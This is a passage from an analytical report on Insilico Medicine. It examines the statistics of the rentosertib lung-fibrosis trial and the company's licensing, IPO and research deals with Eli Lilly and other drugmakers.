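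The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Side effects were about as common on rentosertib as on placebo, and they went away when patients stopped taking the drug. The rarer ones included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. *TechBio 3.0* reports no serious side effects from the drug in the 60 mg group, but that group's 18 people are too few to rule much out. A side effect that affects one patient in 20 has a 40% chance of not appearing in a group that size.

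Attention focused on a secondary result. Forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath) rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of averages reasonably consistent with the data, were 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo.

The drug group's entire interval is above zero, so those patients probably did improve on average during the 12 weeks. It is less certain that they did better than the placebo group. The two averages differ by 118.7 mL, and a rough calculation from the intervals gives a margin of error of about 130 mL, which is just wide enough to include no difference. Insilico Medicine therefore overstates the results by calling them "definitive clinical evidence". *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical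 Development* also mistakenly treats 98.4 mL as a statistically significant gain over placebo, when that figure is the change from the patients' own starting point.

Other measurements give the result some support. Lung capacity tended to improve more at higher doses. Levels of COL1A1, a protein found in scar tissue, fell most in the 60 mg group, and patients with larger falls tended to gain more lung capacity. This is consistent with the drug acting on scarring, but the researchers looked at many proteins, and a few will match the results by chance. The researchers called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC, a US medical news outlet, although coughing improved in the 60 mg group.

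### Why the placebo figure changed

Insilico first announced the results in *A Phase 2 Readout Generates Excitement* (2024), which reported that the placebo group had lost 62.3 mL. That was three times the loss reported in the paper that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025. The figure for the 60 mg group was the same both times, so the gap between the groups shrank by about a quarter, from 160.7 mL to 118.7 mL.

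*AI Meets IPF* gives the new figure without mentioning the old one, but one of its charts contains a likely explanation. The chart shows an extra analysis that excludes two patients, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose. Each patient's lung capacity had differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, so their true starting point was uncertain.

If the 2024 average covered 16 placebo patients and the 2025 average covered all 17, the added patient must have gained about 650 mL in 12 weeks. That would be an extraordinary recovery on a placebo, but a first reading that was 600 mL too low would produce the same number. Insilico has not confirmed this explanation.

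Trials normally count every patient, because researchers could otherwise drop inconvenient ones after seeing the results. The older figure may still be closer to the truth here, because patients on placebo lost 59 to 82 mL in a three-month trial of another IPF drug, nerandomilast, according to Citeline's *Boehringer Gets The First Phase III Hit In IPF For A Decade*. If the explanation is right, a single patient moved rentosertib's placebo average by 42 mL, which shows how easily one patient can change the average in groups this small.

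### What happened to a similar drug in a longer trial

Nerandomilast, from the German company Boehringer Ingelheim, is a useful comparison because in a short trial it also looked as if it might stop the disease. AJMC (2025) reported the results of nerandomilast's Phase III trial of 1,177 patients. The table gives average changes in forced vital capacity.

| Trial | Length | On the drug | On placebo | Difference |
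|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, Phase IIa, 60 mg | 12 weeks | +98.4 mL | −20.3 mL | 118.7 mL |
| Nerandomilast, Phase II, taken alone | 3 months | +5.7 mL | −81.7 mL | 87.4 mL |
| Nerandomilast, Phase II, with a standard drug | 3 months | +2.7 mL | −59.2 mL | 61.9 mL |
| Nerandomilast, Phase III, higher dose | 1 year | −114.7 mL | −183.5 mL | 68.8 mL |

Nerandomilast's advantage over placebo held up quite well in the larger trial, but the gain in lung capacity did not. Patients on the drug still got worse, though more slowly than those on placebo. If rentosertib follows the same course, it could still be a useful medicine, but it would not reverse IPF, which some of its investigators hope it will do.

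It could also fail outright. Nerandomilast was the first IPF drug in a decade to succeed in Phase III, and several others had failed before it. One of them, ziritaxestat, did not slow the loss of lung capacity in either of its two Phase III trials.

### Phase III in China

In 2024 Insilico planned to follow the trial with a Phase IIb study, which would have tested the drug for longer and in more people. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that by June 2025 the company had decided to skip that study in China. The Chinese regulator had given rentosertib "breakthrough therapy" status the month before. Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, told investors that the regulator let the company skip the study because the drug had worked so well. Skipping it saves time, but the choice of dose for Phase III then rests on results from groups of 18 patients.

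Insilico started the Phase III trial in July 2026 and announced the first patient's first dose on 9 September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). It plans to treat 320 patients at 47 centres with rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly rate at which forced vital capacity declines, according to Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能首款AI药物进入III期临床研究* (2026). The researchers will also record how long the disease takes to progress, how well the lungs transfer gas to the blood, and patients' quality of life.

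Ren expects the first results by 2029, which looks realistic. If the trial's sites enroll patients as fast as the Phase IIa sites did, the trial would fill up in about 19 months, and the last patient would finish treatment in the spring of 2029.

Whether 320 patients are enough depends on the size of the drug's benefit. Nerandomilast's Phase III result had a margin of error of about 39 mL, with roughly 390 patients in each group. A similar trial with 160 in each group would have a margin of about 60 mL. It would clearly detect a benefit of 119 mL but could easily miss one of 69 mL, the size of nerandomilast's.

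All the evidence so far comes from patients in China. Insilico's researchers argue that the results should apply elsewhere because these patients resemble those in a large British study. A separate Phase IIa trial in the United States began in February 2024 and was meant to test whether they do, first with 60 patients and later with 40. PlainTrial's *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a copy of the official registry entry, lists the trial as still recruiting, with an estimated completion date of February 2026. But Insilico has since made its US application for the oral drug inactive, citing a change in research strategy, so the trial has probably stopped.

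Insilico is also working on an inhaled version, which should deliver more of the drug to the lungs and less to the rest of the body. The Chinese regulator cleared it for human trials in April 2026. Drug Discovery News noted that any version will have to compete on price, since nintedanib and pirfenidone are about to get cheaper as their patents expire.

### The Exelixis and Stemline licences

Other drugmakers had meanwhile put money into Insilico's molecules. In September 2023 the American company Exelixis agreed to pay $80 million upfront for ISM3091, a cancer drug that blocks USP1, an enzyme cells use to repair their DNA. Tumours with a faulty BRCA gene have already lost one method of repair, so blocking a second may kill them while healthy cells survive.

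This was a large sum for Insilico, whose total revenue for 2023 was a little over $50 million. (The company records upfront payments gradually, as it hands a drug over to the buyer.) The sum equals about a quarter of the $308 million Insilico had earned from all its drug deals by the end of June 2026.

Stemline, part of the Italian drug group Menarini, holds the rights to two more cancer drugs. ISM5043 is for a common type of breast cancer. ISM9682 blocks KIF18A, a protein that moves chromosomes when a cell divides, and is meant for tumours with unstable chromosomes. Stemline has given ISM9682 to the first patient in a Phase I trial, which earned Insilico a milestone payment.

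All three drugs are still at an early stage. In August 2026 Insilico counted one drug in Phase III, one in Phase II and eight in Phase I. It owned the two most advanced drugs outright, so none of the drugs it had licensed to other companies had got past Phase I.

Zhavoronkov regards licensing as a harder test than taking a drug into the next phase of trials, because 60 to 100 or more of the buyer's people examine every feature of the molecule. A buyer's chemists can repeat the experiments and compare the molecule with its rivals, and a company that pays $80 million has good reason to be thorough. The licences are therefore fairly strong evidence that Insilico makes good molecules, but much weaker evidence that the drugs will help patients, which the buyers had no way of knowing.

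### Whether AI design improves a drug's chances

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that AI has made drug development more successful. Insilico's tools save time before human trials, but most drugs fail during those trials, and a better-designed molecule doesn't help if it acts on the wrong target. Insilico's researchers accepted much of this in *AI Meets IPF*. The paper says that faster discovery is useless unless the drugs prove safe and effective in trials, and that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it all the way through.

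Insilico's preference for established targets makes its record harder to interpret. If one of its 27 "best-in-class" drugs succeeds, much of the credit will belong to the researchers who worked out its target's biology. The six drugs with new targets are a better test of PandaOmics, but of those, only rentosertib has results from a controlled trial in patients.

Even an approval would not show that AI improves a drug's odds of success. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and Insilico's drugs are no better than average, the company would still have a 65% chance of at least one approval with ten drugs in trials. Showing an improvement would require several of the ten to succeed, or other companies with similar methods to report their failures as fully as their successes.

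Insilico's main reply is rentosertib itself. When the Phase III trial began, Zhavoronkov said that "this is no longer only a speed story", because AI had found a new target and designed a new molecule for it, and the drug had then shown signs of working in patients. Rentosertib is a fair answer to the claim that AI can only copy existing drugs, but it is weak evidence about success rates because it is only one drug, and the earlier trial was too small to confirm its benefit.

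The company also cites the number of candidates it produces. It named nine in the first eight months of 2026, and Zhavoronkov said he knew of no large drugmaker that could match this in small molecules. More candidates should mean more approved drugs even if each one's chances stay the same, but they would also mean more failures in trials, which cost far more than discovery does.

Zhavoronkov told investors that, historically, less than 1% of projects that start from a new target have ended in an approved drug, and that Insilico should expect some failures of its own.

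## November and December 2025: a research collaboration and a shareholding

On 10 November 2025, Insilico announced that its scientists would discover new drug molecules for Lilly. The companies had not publicised their 2023 software licence when they signed it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly continues AI push, inking $100M-plus research pact with Insilico*, so this was their first deal to make news. Seven weeks later, Lilly became a shareholder by investing $5 million in Insilico's Hong Kong listing.

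### What the companies announced

In the November announcement, Insilico Medicine agreed to "generate, design, and optimize candidate compounds against targets defined under the agreement". Lilly would contribute its knowledge of diseases and drug development. Insilico could receive over $100 million in total, including an upfront payment, milestone payments and tiered royalties on sales of any resulting drug.

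Neither company has disclosed the size of the upfront payment, the number of targets, what they are, or which diseases they relate to. The announcement doesn't make clear who chose the targets. WSGR, the law firm that advised Insilico, published the same terms and no others.

It is hard to estimate the number of targets from the $100 million total because Insilico's prices vary so much. Insilico Medicine's *申請版本*, a Chinese-language draft of its prospectus with figures up to June 2025, describes two older contracts. The French drugmaker Sanofi agreed in 2022 to pay up to $200.5 million in milestones for each target. Fosun, the Chinese drugmaker that also uses Insilico's software, agreed in 2021 to pay a few million dollars for each of its discovery projects. $100 million would cover about half of one target at Sanofi's rates and more than a dozen at Fosun's. Lilly's agreement has at least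 two targets, since the announcement uses the plural, so the most it can pay for each is probably well below Sanofi's figure.

Insilico's accounts put a rough ceiling on Lilly's upfront payment. The company recorded about $24.9 million from drug work for all its partners in the second half of 2025, and at the end of the year it also held $2.1 million that customers had paid for work it had not yet done. If Lilly's payment fell due in 2025 rather than 2026, those two sums include it, so it was at most about $27 million. It was probably much less, because the sums also include other partners' payments.

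### From an agreed target to a molecule

The Sanofi and Fosun contracts are the best available guide to how the work for Lilly would proceed, although Lilly may have negotiated different terms.

The partners first have to agree on a target, which is delicate because a drugmaker's list of targets reveals its plans. Fosun selects a target and Insilico approves it. Sanofi doesn't need Insilico's approval, but Insilico can exclude some targets in advance: those of its own current or possible future drugs, those it has promised to other partners, and those it wants to use to demonstrate its AI.

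A similar clause in Lilly's contract would have ruled out some of the targets Lilly cares about most. Insilico was already working on its own drug to activate the GLP-1 receptor, as Lilly's tirzepatide does.

The first payments are due around this point. Sanofi paid $12.5 million upfront for three targets and would owe another $9.0 million if it added three more. Fosun's contract includes fees for starting projects.

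Insilico then follows a research plan for each target, designing and testing molecules until one is good enough to be a preclinical candidate. Some partners agree to pay for progress during this stage. The French drugmaker Servier, for example, agreed to up to $32 million in upfront and "near-term R&D" payments for a cancer collaboration worth up to $888 million.

When Insilico has molecules that meet the agreed criteria, it sends the partner a written report with the supporting data. Sanofi can run further experiments at its own expense before deciding whether to take a molecule forward. Fosun can exercise its option by paying $1.5 million for the candidate.

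The criteria and the partner's right to refuse are important protections. A supplier paid for each candidate has a reason to declare one too early, and a weak molecule may not fail until the partner has spent millions on safety studies and trials.

After the handover, Sanofi alone controls human trials, dealings with regulators, and sales. Insilico's remaining income from the molecule depends on how well Sanofi develops it.

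The table compares when payments fall due in the two contracts.

| Point in the work | Sanofi, signed 2022 | Fosun's discovery projects, signed 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing, or starting on a target | $12.5m for three targets; $9.0m for three more | $3.0m for the first one or two projects; $1.5m for the next one or two |
| The partner takes over a candidate | Any payment is part of the milestones below | $1.5m per target |
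| Later milestones | Up to $200.5m per target | $3.0m per project |
| Sales | Royalties | None listed |

Sanofi would pay Insilico about $1.2 billion before royalties if it named all six targets and every milestone came due. By the end of June 2025, more than two and a half years after signing, Insilico had recorded $12.5 million from the contract, equal to the first upfront payment, and all of it came in 2022 and 2023. Sanofi had apparently not triggered a milestone or added the other three targets, even though Insilico says it needs only 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate. Insilico hasn't explained why. Sanofi may have changed its plans, the molecules may not have met its criteria, or the first milestone may come only at a later stage of development.

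Fosun's agreement had produced more, $24.3 million by the same date, and all four of its discovery projects had started. Much of that money relates to a separate part of the agreement, under which the companies are jointly developing ISM8207, a cancer drug Insilico had already started work on. Fosun paid $7.0 million upfront for its share in the drug. The companies split its research costs equally up to the end of Phase I and will also split any profits or losses.

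At Insilico's average speed, a project that began in November 2025 would reach its first candidate between November 2026 and May 2027.

### What Lilly gained over the software licence

Under the 2023 licence, Lilly's chemists ran Chemistry42 themselves and had to arrange their own experiments. The new agreement gave Lilly the services of the people who built the software and the use of their laboratories and contractors. By the time of the later draft prospectus, Insilico had 247 research scientists, with 110 working on AI drug discovery and 137 on developing its drug candidates. Members of the core team had previously worked at Lilly and other companies.

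Insilico worked with 61 companies on drug discovery in the first half of 2025, up from 40 in 2022. Most of the projects must have been small, because discovery revenue in 2024 was $3.1 million, an average of about $57,000 for each of that year's 55 customers. Discovery revenue rose to $25.0 million in 2025, but Insilico doesn't report how much of the increase came from Lilly.

A collaboration also costs far more than software. In 2025, Insilico's most expensive one-year subscription to its hosted tools was $200,000, and its most expensive installed version was $525,000. Sanofi's first upfront payment was about $4.2 million per target, eight times the price of that installed version. Lilly's price per target may be lower, but the comparison gives an idea of how much of the cost of finding a drug comes from people and experiments.

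In return, Insilico shares the risk of failure. It loses money on a project if the work costs more than the upfront fee and produces no useful molecule.

Lilly's need for the help is less obvious, since it had about 12,000 research and development staff of its own. It may have wanted extra capacity, because a drugmaker with many targets can have outsiders work on some of them without hiring anyone. It may also have seen a small collaboration as an inexpensive way to test Insilico. After two years of using Chemistry42, Lilly knew how well the software worked for its own chemists, but it had not seen what Insilico's chemists could do with it on a target Lilly cared about.

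### Who owns the molecules

Insilico's annual report divides the company's drug work into three kinds. Insilico develops some drugs for itself, and it keeps some of the rights to others that it develops with partners or licenses out. It also takes part in collaborations "without retaining any IP rights" (intellectual property rights, mainly patents). The report describes the November agreement with Lilly but doesn't assign it to any of these kinds.

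The other evidence about who owns the molecules is inconclusive. Both Insilico and its lawyers called the deal a "research and licensing collaboration", and a company can only license what it owns. But the licence might cover the software or know-how that Lilly needs to use the molecules, while Lilly owns the molecules themselves. The royalties don't settle the question either, because a buyer can agree to pay royalties on a molecule it owns outright.

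The word "license" in a contract's title reveals little about who owns the resulting intellectual property. Sanofi's contract with Insilico also has the word in its title, yet Insilico cites it as an example of discovery work whose intellectual property Insilico doesn't exclusively own. Like Sanofi's contract, Lilly's agreement involves a large drugmaker, a set of targets, and milestones followed by tiered royalties. Lilly probably owns or fully controls whatever Insilico designs for it, but the filings don't confirm this.

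Ownership would matter most if Lilly dropped a molecule, as large drugmakers often do for purely commercial reasons. If Insilico had kept rights in the molecule, it might be able to develop it or offer it to someone else. Otherwise, the molecule could sit unused at Lilly, and Insilico would earn nothing more from it.

The experimental results are also valuable. Insilico tells shareholders that Pharma.AI learns from data produced by its own drug projects and by its "strategic collaborations". If Lilly's contract allows this, experiments Lilly paid for could improve software its competitors use, including Novo Nordisk, its main rival in obesity drugs. A customer in Lilly's position would normally try to restrict such use, but the companies haven't disclosed what they agreed.

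### Lilly's other AI investments

Lilly was spending on AI in several other ways that autumn. In late October 2025, about two weeks before the Insilico announcement, it said it would build a supercomputer with the chipmaker Nvidia. The machine would power what the companies called an "AI factory", which would take in data, train models on the results of experiments by Lilly's scientists, and use them to make predictions. Fierce Biotech reported that Lilly planned to use it to discover molecules and shorten drug development.

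Lilly also runs TuneLab, a platform that gives young biotechnology companies access to some of its AI models. The companies benefit from Lilly's data without needing laboratories as large as Lilly's, and in return they supply their own data, which Lilly uses to train further models. Participants include Circle Pharma, which works on drugs made from ring-shaped molecules, and insitro, which, like Insilico, uses AI to discover drugs.

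With TuneLab, Lilly owns models that other companies want to use, as Insilico did in 2023. Insilico charged for its software, while Lilly asks for data, which it can use to improve its models and which is much harder to buy.

Insilico was therefore one of several outside sources of AI and data for Lilly, and a fairly small one. Lilly was also building the means to do similar work itself, so Insilico had to compete with Lilly's own scientists as well as with other suppliers. Lilly still had reason to collaborate, because a supercomputer can't make or test a molecule, and even a company with excellent models has a limited number of chemists.

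### The Hong Kong listing

Insilico's shares began trading on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 30 December 2025. The company had dropped earlier applications to list, according to pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO*. This time it sold 94.7 million new shares at HK$24.05 each. *Insilico Medicine Announces HK$2.28 Billion IPO* (2025), published by Cooley, the law firm that advised the banks, called the IPO the largest biotechnology listing in Hong Kong that year.

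Fifteen cornerstone investors had promised to buy $115 million of the shares, about 39% of the offering. Lilly and the Chinese technology group Tencent each committed $5 million, while Oaktree, Schroders, Temasek and UBS Asset Management each committed $15 million. Pandaily's *AI Drug Discovery Pioneer InSilico Medicine Launches Hong Kong IPO* reported that Lilly had never before been a cornerstone investor in a biotech listing.

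The upfront payment in the licence that Lilly signed with Insilico in March 2026 is also $115 million, but the two sums are unrelated. Lilly supplied only about 4% of the cornerstone money, but it alone owes the 2026 payment, which is for rights to drugs.

In the allotment results, which list who received shares, Insilico Medicine gives Lilly 1,617,500 shares out of 557,418,500 in the whole company. The cost and the size of the stake follow from these figures:

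1,617,500 × HK$24.05 = HK$38.9 million, or about $5 million

1,617,500 ÷ 557,418,500 = 0.29%

At the offer price, Insilico was worth about HK$13.4 billion ($1.72 billion). In January 2026 the banks used their right to have Insilico issue another 14.2 million shares, which reduced Lilly's stake to 0.28%.

Lilly's $5 million purchase was tiny by its own standards, equal to 40 minutes of its average 2025 revenue. Lilly and Oaktree bought only the shares they had promised to buy, while every other cornerstone investor, or a firm close to it, took extra shares in the main offering.

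Insilico probably benefited more from Lilly's name than from its money. It didn't need Lilly's money to fill the offering, since institutions asked for 26 times the shares available to them and the public asked for 1,427 times theirs. But investors who couldn't judge the technology could see that one of the world's largest drugmakers had used the software, hired the scientists and then bought shares. In the annual report, Zhavoronkov told shareholders that the list of cornerstone investors "signals a profound cross-industry confidence" in Insilico's AI. Lilly's $5 million investment is weak evidence of that, because losing all of it would barely affect a company of Lilly's size.

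### Lilly and Lilly Asia Ventures

Some accounts of Insilico's investors include Lilly Asia Ventures, a venture capital firm whose purchases were separate from Lilly's. Confusing the two can make Lilly's stake look much older and larger than it is. FII Institute's *Investor Briefing FII Innovators Pitch Insilico Medicine* (2025), published two months before the listing, names the firm among Insilico's notable investors.

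The allotment results treat the two as unrelated shareholders. Three funds with the firm's initials, LAV, already held 17.7 million shares, 11 times as many as Lilly bought and about 3.2% of the company after the listing. According to the same document, Lilly was neither an existing shareholder nor a close associate of one, so its own investment in Insilico began with the listing.

### What the shares gave Lilly

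The shares gave Lilly a small part of any rise or fall in Insilico's value, and the votes that go with 0.29% of the company. The allotment results mention no right to Insilico's technology or to private information about its research. Lilly paid the same price per share as everyone else. In Hong Kong, cornerstone investors normally get a guaranteed allocation and no other special benefit. That guarantee had some value, since only about 8% of public applicants received any shares.

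Lilly didn't gain a seat on the board. Insilico Medicine named eight directors the day before the listing, and the same eight were still in office when it published its annual report in spring 2026. Any access Lilly had to the company's tools and scientists came from its contracts as a customer. The allotment results list Lilly separately, as the only customer or supplier among the investors who received shares, to tell other shareholders about the connection.

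Insilico pooled Lilly's money with the other investors'. It planned to spend 48% of the proceeds on trials of its most advanced drugs and 20% on earlier drug projects. The trial spending included the largest single item, 21% of the proceeds for a later-stage US trial of rentosertib, the lung drug, but Insilico has since made its US application for the oral version inactive. Another 15% was for new AI models and 12% for its automated laboratory, both of which might help with work for Lilly.

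Insilico's listing mattered more to Lilly than its own stake in Insilico did, because the listing made Insilico a safer supplier. A drug collaboration can last many years, and a partner that runs out of money may have to abandon it halfway. Insilico's operations used $76.8 million of cash in 2025, and it had needed to raise $110 million from private investors that March. After the listing it had $393.3 million in the bank, enough for about five years at the 2025 rate.

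The annual report nevertheless shows a loss of $352.3 million for 2025. Most of it, $296.7 million, is a non-cash accounting charge. Insilico had counted earlier investors' preferred shares as debt, and the value of that debt rose sharply when the shares converted into ordinary ones at the listing. The conversion also eliminated the debt.

Lilly agreed not to sell its shares until after 29 June 2026, six months after the listing. The other cornerstone investors accepted the same restriction, and Zhavoronkov had to keep his shares for a year. Lilly therefore couldn't sell when it signed the much larger licence with Insilico in March 2026, so it couldn't take a quick profit on any rise in the share price that followed. It has been free to sell since the end of June, and it could have sold its whole stake without telling the public, because Hong Kong generally requires shareholders to disclose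 their dealings only once they hold 5% of a company.

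## March 2026: exclusive rights to drug programs

On 29 March 2026, Insilico Medicine announced its largest agreement with Lilly and set out the terms in a short filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Lilly receives an exclusive worldwide licence to develop, make and sell certain oral drugs designed by Insilico and not yet tested in people. The companies will also do joint research on several targets that Lilly selects.

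The research resembles what Lilly commissioned in November 2025, but Lilly had never before licensed drugs that Insilico had started on its own.

### The terms

Insilico can receive $115 million upfront and up to roughly $2.6 billion in milestone payments for development progress, regulatory approvals and sales, for a total of about $2.75 billion. Lilly would pay tiered royalties on top of that total.

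Insilico made the filing voluntarily to keep shareholders informed. Neither company has published the contract or disclosed how the money is divided between the existing drugs and the new research, but the drugs probably account for most of the upfront payment. The November 2025 research agreement was worth a little over $100 million even with all milestones and royalties included, while Exelixis had agreed to pay $80 million upfront for a single Insilico cancer drug.

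*Lilly and Nimbus Forge US$1.3 B Collaboration to Develop Oral Obesity Treatment* (Udar, 2026) describes another Lilly deal, with Nimbus Therapeutics, which also uses AI to help design drugs. Nimbus will work with Lilly on new obesity pills for $55 million in upfront and near-term payments, less than half of what Insilico gets upfront.

Insilico gave a few more details the next day at an online briefing for journalists. According to Yao's *27.5亿美元全球大单落定 AI制药行业开启全球价值兑现期*, Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, said the milestones run from the choice of a preclinical candidate through all three phases of human trials to sales. Some of the $2.75 billion therefore depends on molecules that had not yet reached the candidate stage, which would include any from the joint research.

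Ren also put the chance of reaching the "core" milestones at 60% to 70%. That is far higher than an average preclinical drug's chance of reaching the market, so he presumably meant the earlier milestones.

### What the licence allows

In the usual legal sense, an exclusive licence excludes everyone except the licensee, even the owner. Insilico can therefore keep its patents on the drugs, but it can't develop or sell the drugs itself. Lilly's rights also cover manufacturing, so Insilico has no automatic role in supplying the drugs.

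"Worldwide" means Lilly can sell the drugs in every country, including China. Insilico has often licensed rights by region instead. In 2025, for example, it licensed the Greater China rights to a pain drug that blocks a protein called Nav1.8 to an unnamed partner and kept the rights everywhere else. With worldwide rights, Lilly needn't worry that another company will run a badly designed trial of the same molecule or undercut its price in a neighbouring country.

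The filing refers to "novel oral therapeutics in preclinical development for certain indications", but it is unclear whether "for certain indications" limits the licence. An indication is a disease or condition that a drug treats. The phrase may only describe what Insilico was developing the drugs for, or it may mean that Lilly can use them only for those diseases and Insilico can develop the same molecules for others.

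Dividing the rights to a molecule by disease is possible but awkward. If one company finds a liver problem in its trial, the other company's drug has the same problem. Doctors may also prescribe whichever version is cheaper, whatever disease its maker tested it for. Dividing the rights would be especially hard with a GLP-1 drug, since the same molecule can treat both diabetes and obesity, as Lilly's tirzepatide does.

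Yao's account supports the simpler meaning. In her Chinese wording, Lilly gets exclusive worldwide rights to a drug "aimed at particular indications", so the phrase describes the drug and does not limit Lilly's rights to those indications. The contract could still contain a restriction that neither company has mentioned.

The licence leaves Insilico free to design other drugs, apparently including drugs for obesity. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine's *Breaking the Safety Barrier* (2026) described a new one, ISM1354, which blocks the receptor for GIP, the second gut hormone that tirzepatide imitates. Drugs that block this receptor and drugs that activate it both seem to help with weight loss, for reasons that researchers still debate. Licences often forbid the seller to work on the same target for some years, but the companies haven't disclosed whether this one does.

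The companies also haven't disclosed how much effort Lilly must put into developing the drugs. A licence commonly requires the buyer to make reasonable efforts, and returns the rights to the seller if the buyer stops development. Without such terms, Lilly could shelve a drug because it competes with one of Lilly's own.

### The mistake about Pharma.AI

Some reports misdescribed the licence. HLTH's *Insilico Medicine Signs $2.75B AI Drug Discovery Partnership With Eli Lilly* (2026) says that Lilly gained an exclusive global licence to use Pharma.AI. The filing uses "exclusive" only for the oral drugs and mentions Pharma.AI in a separate sentence, as what Insilico will contribute to the joint research.

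Insilico continued to sell its software and design drugs for other companies after the deal, which confirms that Lilly did not have exclusive use of Pharma.AI. Insilico reported software revenue of $2.7 million for the first half of 2026, up from $2.0 million a year earlier, and signed new research deals with SK Biopharmaceuticals in June and Takeda in July.

TechTarget's *Eli Lilly expands Insilico pact with $2.75B AI drug discovery deal* described the drug rights correctly but presented the $115 million as a payment for access to Pharma.AI. That is implausible because Insilico's most expensive installed software cost $525,000 in 2025, so $115 million would have paid for more than 200 copies.

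The exclusive rights that Insilico announced for Lilly cover only the drugs Insilico already had, and Insilico has not disclosed who will control new drugs from the joint research. Kartal Allen (2026) went further than the announcement in *Eli Lilly and Insilico Medicine forge $2.75bn AI-driven R&D pact*, writing that Lilly will have exclusive worldwide rights to any candidate that comes out of the agreement. That may well be true, because large drugmakers usually insist on such rights when they choose the targets.

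Insilico's publicity probably contributed to the confusion. The headline of its stock-exchange filing mentioned "pipeline licensing" before AI drug discovery. The headline of the press release called the same deal a "Global R&D Collaboration", and its first paragraph described how Lilly would use Insilico's "AI engine". The licence came up only in the subheading and the second paragraph. A reporter reading quickly could easily conclude that Lilly had licensed the engine.

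### What the two companies wanted

In Insilico Medicine's press release, Zhavoronkov said that the company's AI could find "multi-purpose targets driving multiple diseases at the same time", and he called the agreement "a testament to the power of AI". In the same release, Andrew Adams, who runs molecule discovery at Lilly, called Insilico's abilities a "powerful complement" to Lilly's expertise in human trials. He said the deal would let Lilly explore "novel mechanisms" and find promising candidates faster.

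Neither man mentioned the drugs that Lilly had just licensed. Adams's comments about novel mechanisms, or new ways of treating a disease, fit the joint research much better than the licence. Insilico described the licensed drugs as potentially "best-in-class", its term for drugs that aim to improve on rivals with the same target. Adams may have emphasised new mechanisms because he is responsible for finding new molecules.

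Zhavoronkov was more direct about the drugs in interviews. *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration* reports that he said Lilly had bought rights to specific drug candidates, "not just access to the technology", and would lead their development and sale. This message was more valuable to Insilico because a licence is better evidence of good molecules than a software subscription.

In STAT's *AI drug developer Insilico Medicine and Lilly ink commercialization deal*, he said that "Lilly is better in AI than Insilico," but that no other company was. The Decoder's *Eli Lilly signs $2.75 billion deal with AI drug developer Insilico Medicine* cites his milder claim to CNBC that Lilly was ahead in some areas of AI. He may have been flattering a new partner. But if he was even partly right, Lilly had much more reason to pay $115 million for finished molecules that would have taken its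 own chemists a year or more to match than for better software.

Adams was also chairing Insilico's new "Longevity Board" by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). He may have taken the position after the deal, and such a board doesn't necessarily influence contracts. But with this role, he isn't praising the company as a detached customer.

### Which drugs Lilly licensed

Insilico has never named the licensed drugs, and accounts differ on how many there are. The press release described a "portfolio of programs spanning multiple therapeutic areas". In her report of the briefing a day later, Yao wrote that Lilly had licensed one oral drug. She used the Chinese phrase 一款, which explicitly means a single product, so the discrepancy isn't a translation error.

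The best-known claim about the deal is that it includes a GLP-1 drug. The Financial Times reported this on the morning of the announcement, citing unnamed sources. Reuters summarised the story but could not verify it (Jaiswal, 2026, *Eli Lilly to sign $2 billion deal for AI drug development*). According to the story, Lilly would get exclusive rights to sell a GLP-1 drug for diabetes, pay $115 million upfront, and owe more than $2 billion in total if the drug met its targets.

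The sources evidently knew a good deal about the agreement, since they gave the right day and the exact upfront payment before either company had announced anything. That makes it more likely that they were right about the drug. However, pharmaphorum's *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn into Insilico alliance* noted that the Financial Times also called Lilly a major investor in Insilico through an Asian venture capital arm. The newspaper had apparently confused Lilly with Lilly Asia Ventures, a separate shareholder.

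STAT found separate evidence on Insilico's website, where the company had recently changed its list of drugs to show that an undisclosed partner had licensed a GLP-1 program. When STAT asked which drugs Lilly had taken, Zhavoronkov declined to say, but said that "nobody is better than them" in the diseases concerned. He also said that he takes tirzepatide himself and wants "to develop the next one". Lilly is the leader in diabetes and obesity drugs, so the remarks fit a GLP-1 program, though he might have said something similar about other fields.

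When *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration* asked him about GLP-1, he said that Insilico does not comment on specific drugs, then added that "public reporting" suggested the portfolio might include a GLP-1 program. He was only repeating what journalists had written, so his answer neither confirms nor denies that it does.

### What the pipeline charts add

The chart of drug programs in Insilico Medicine's 2025 annual report includes an unnamed drug for "metabolic diseases" that activates the GLP-1 receptor. The chart describes it as a "long half-life agonist for once-weekly administration". According to a note under the chart, every program is oral unless marked otherwise, so this drug is a pill. It is still preclinical, and its partner is undisclosed.

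The chart also shows where Insilico still holds rights to each drug. It lists no territory for the three cancer drugs that Exelixis and Stemline licensed, or for the GLP-1 drug. Another company therefore seems to hold the worldwide rights to the GLP-1 drug, as Lilly does to the drugs in the March agreement.

The timing also fits. *Insilico Unveils Portfolio of Unique Cardiometabolic Assets* (7 November 2025) presented eight drug programs for heart and metabolic diseases and gave an address for Insilico's business-development team. Two were GLP-1 drugs, one taken daily and the other weekly, and Insilico still described both as its own. It must have licensed the weekly one between that date and the publication of the annual report at the end of March 2026.

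The table follows all eight programs from the November presentation to the chart in Insilico's 2026 interim report, which was current on 14 August.

| Program | Stage in November 2025 | Rights in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activates the GLP-1 receptor, weekly pill | At or near preclinical candidate | Undisclosed partner; no territory left for Insilico |
| Activates the GLP-1 receptor, daily pill | Safety studies before human trials | Not on the chart |
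| Blocks the GIP receptor | Lead optimisation | Insilico, worldwide |
| Activates the receptors for amylin and calcitonin, two hormones | Early leads | Not on the chart |
| Activates APJ, a receptor involved in heart function and metabolism | Lead optimisation | Insilico, worldwide |
| Lowers Lp(a), a particle in the blood linked to heart disease | Lead optimisation | Insilico, worldwide |
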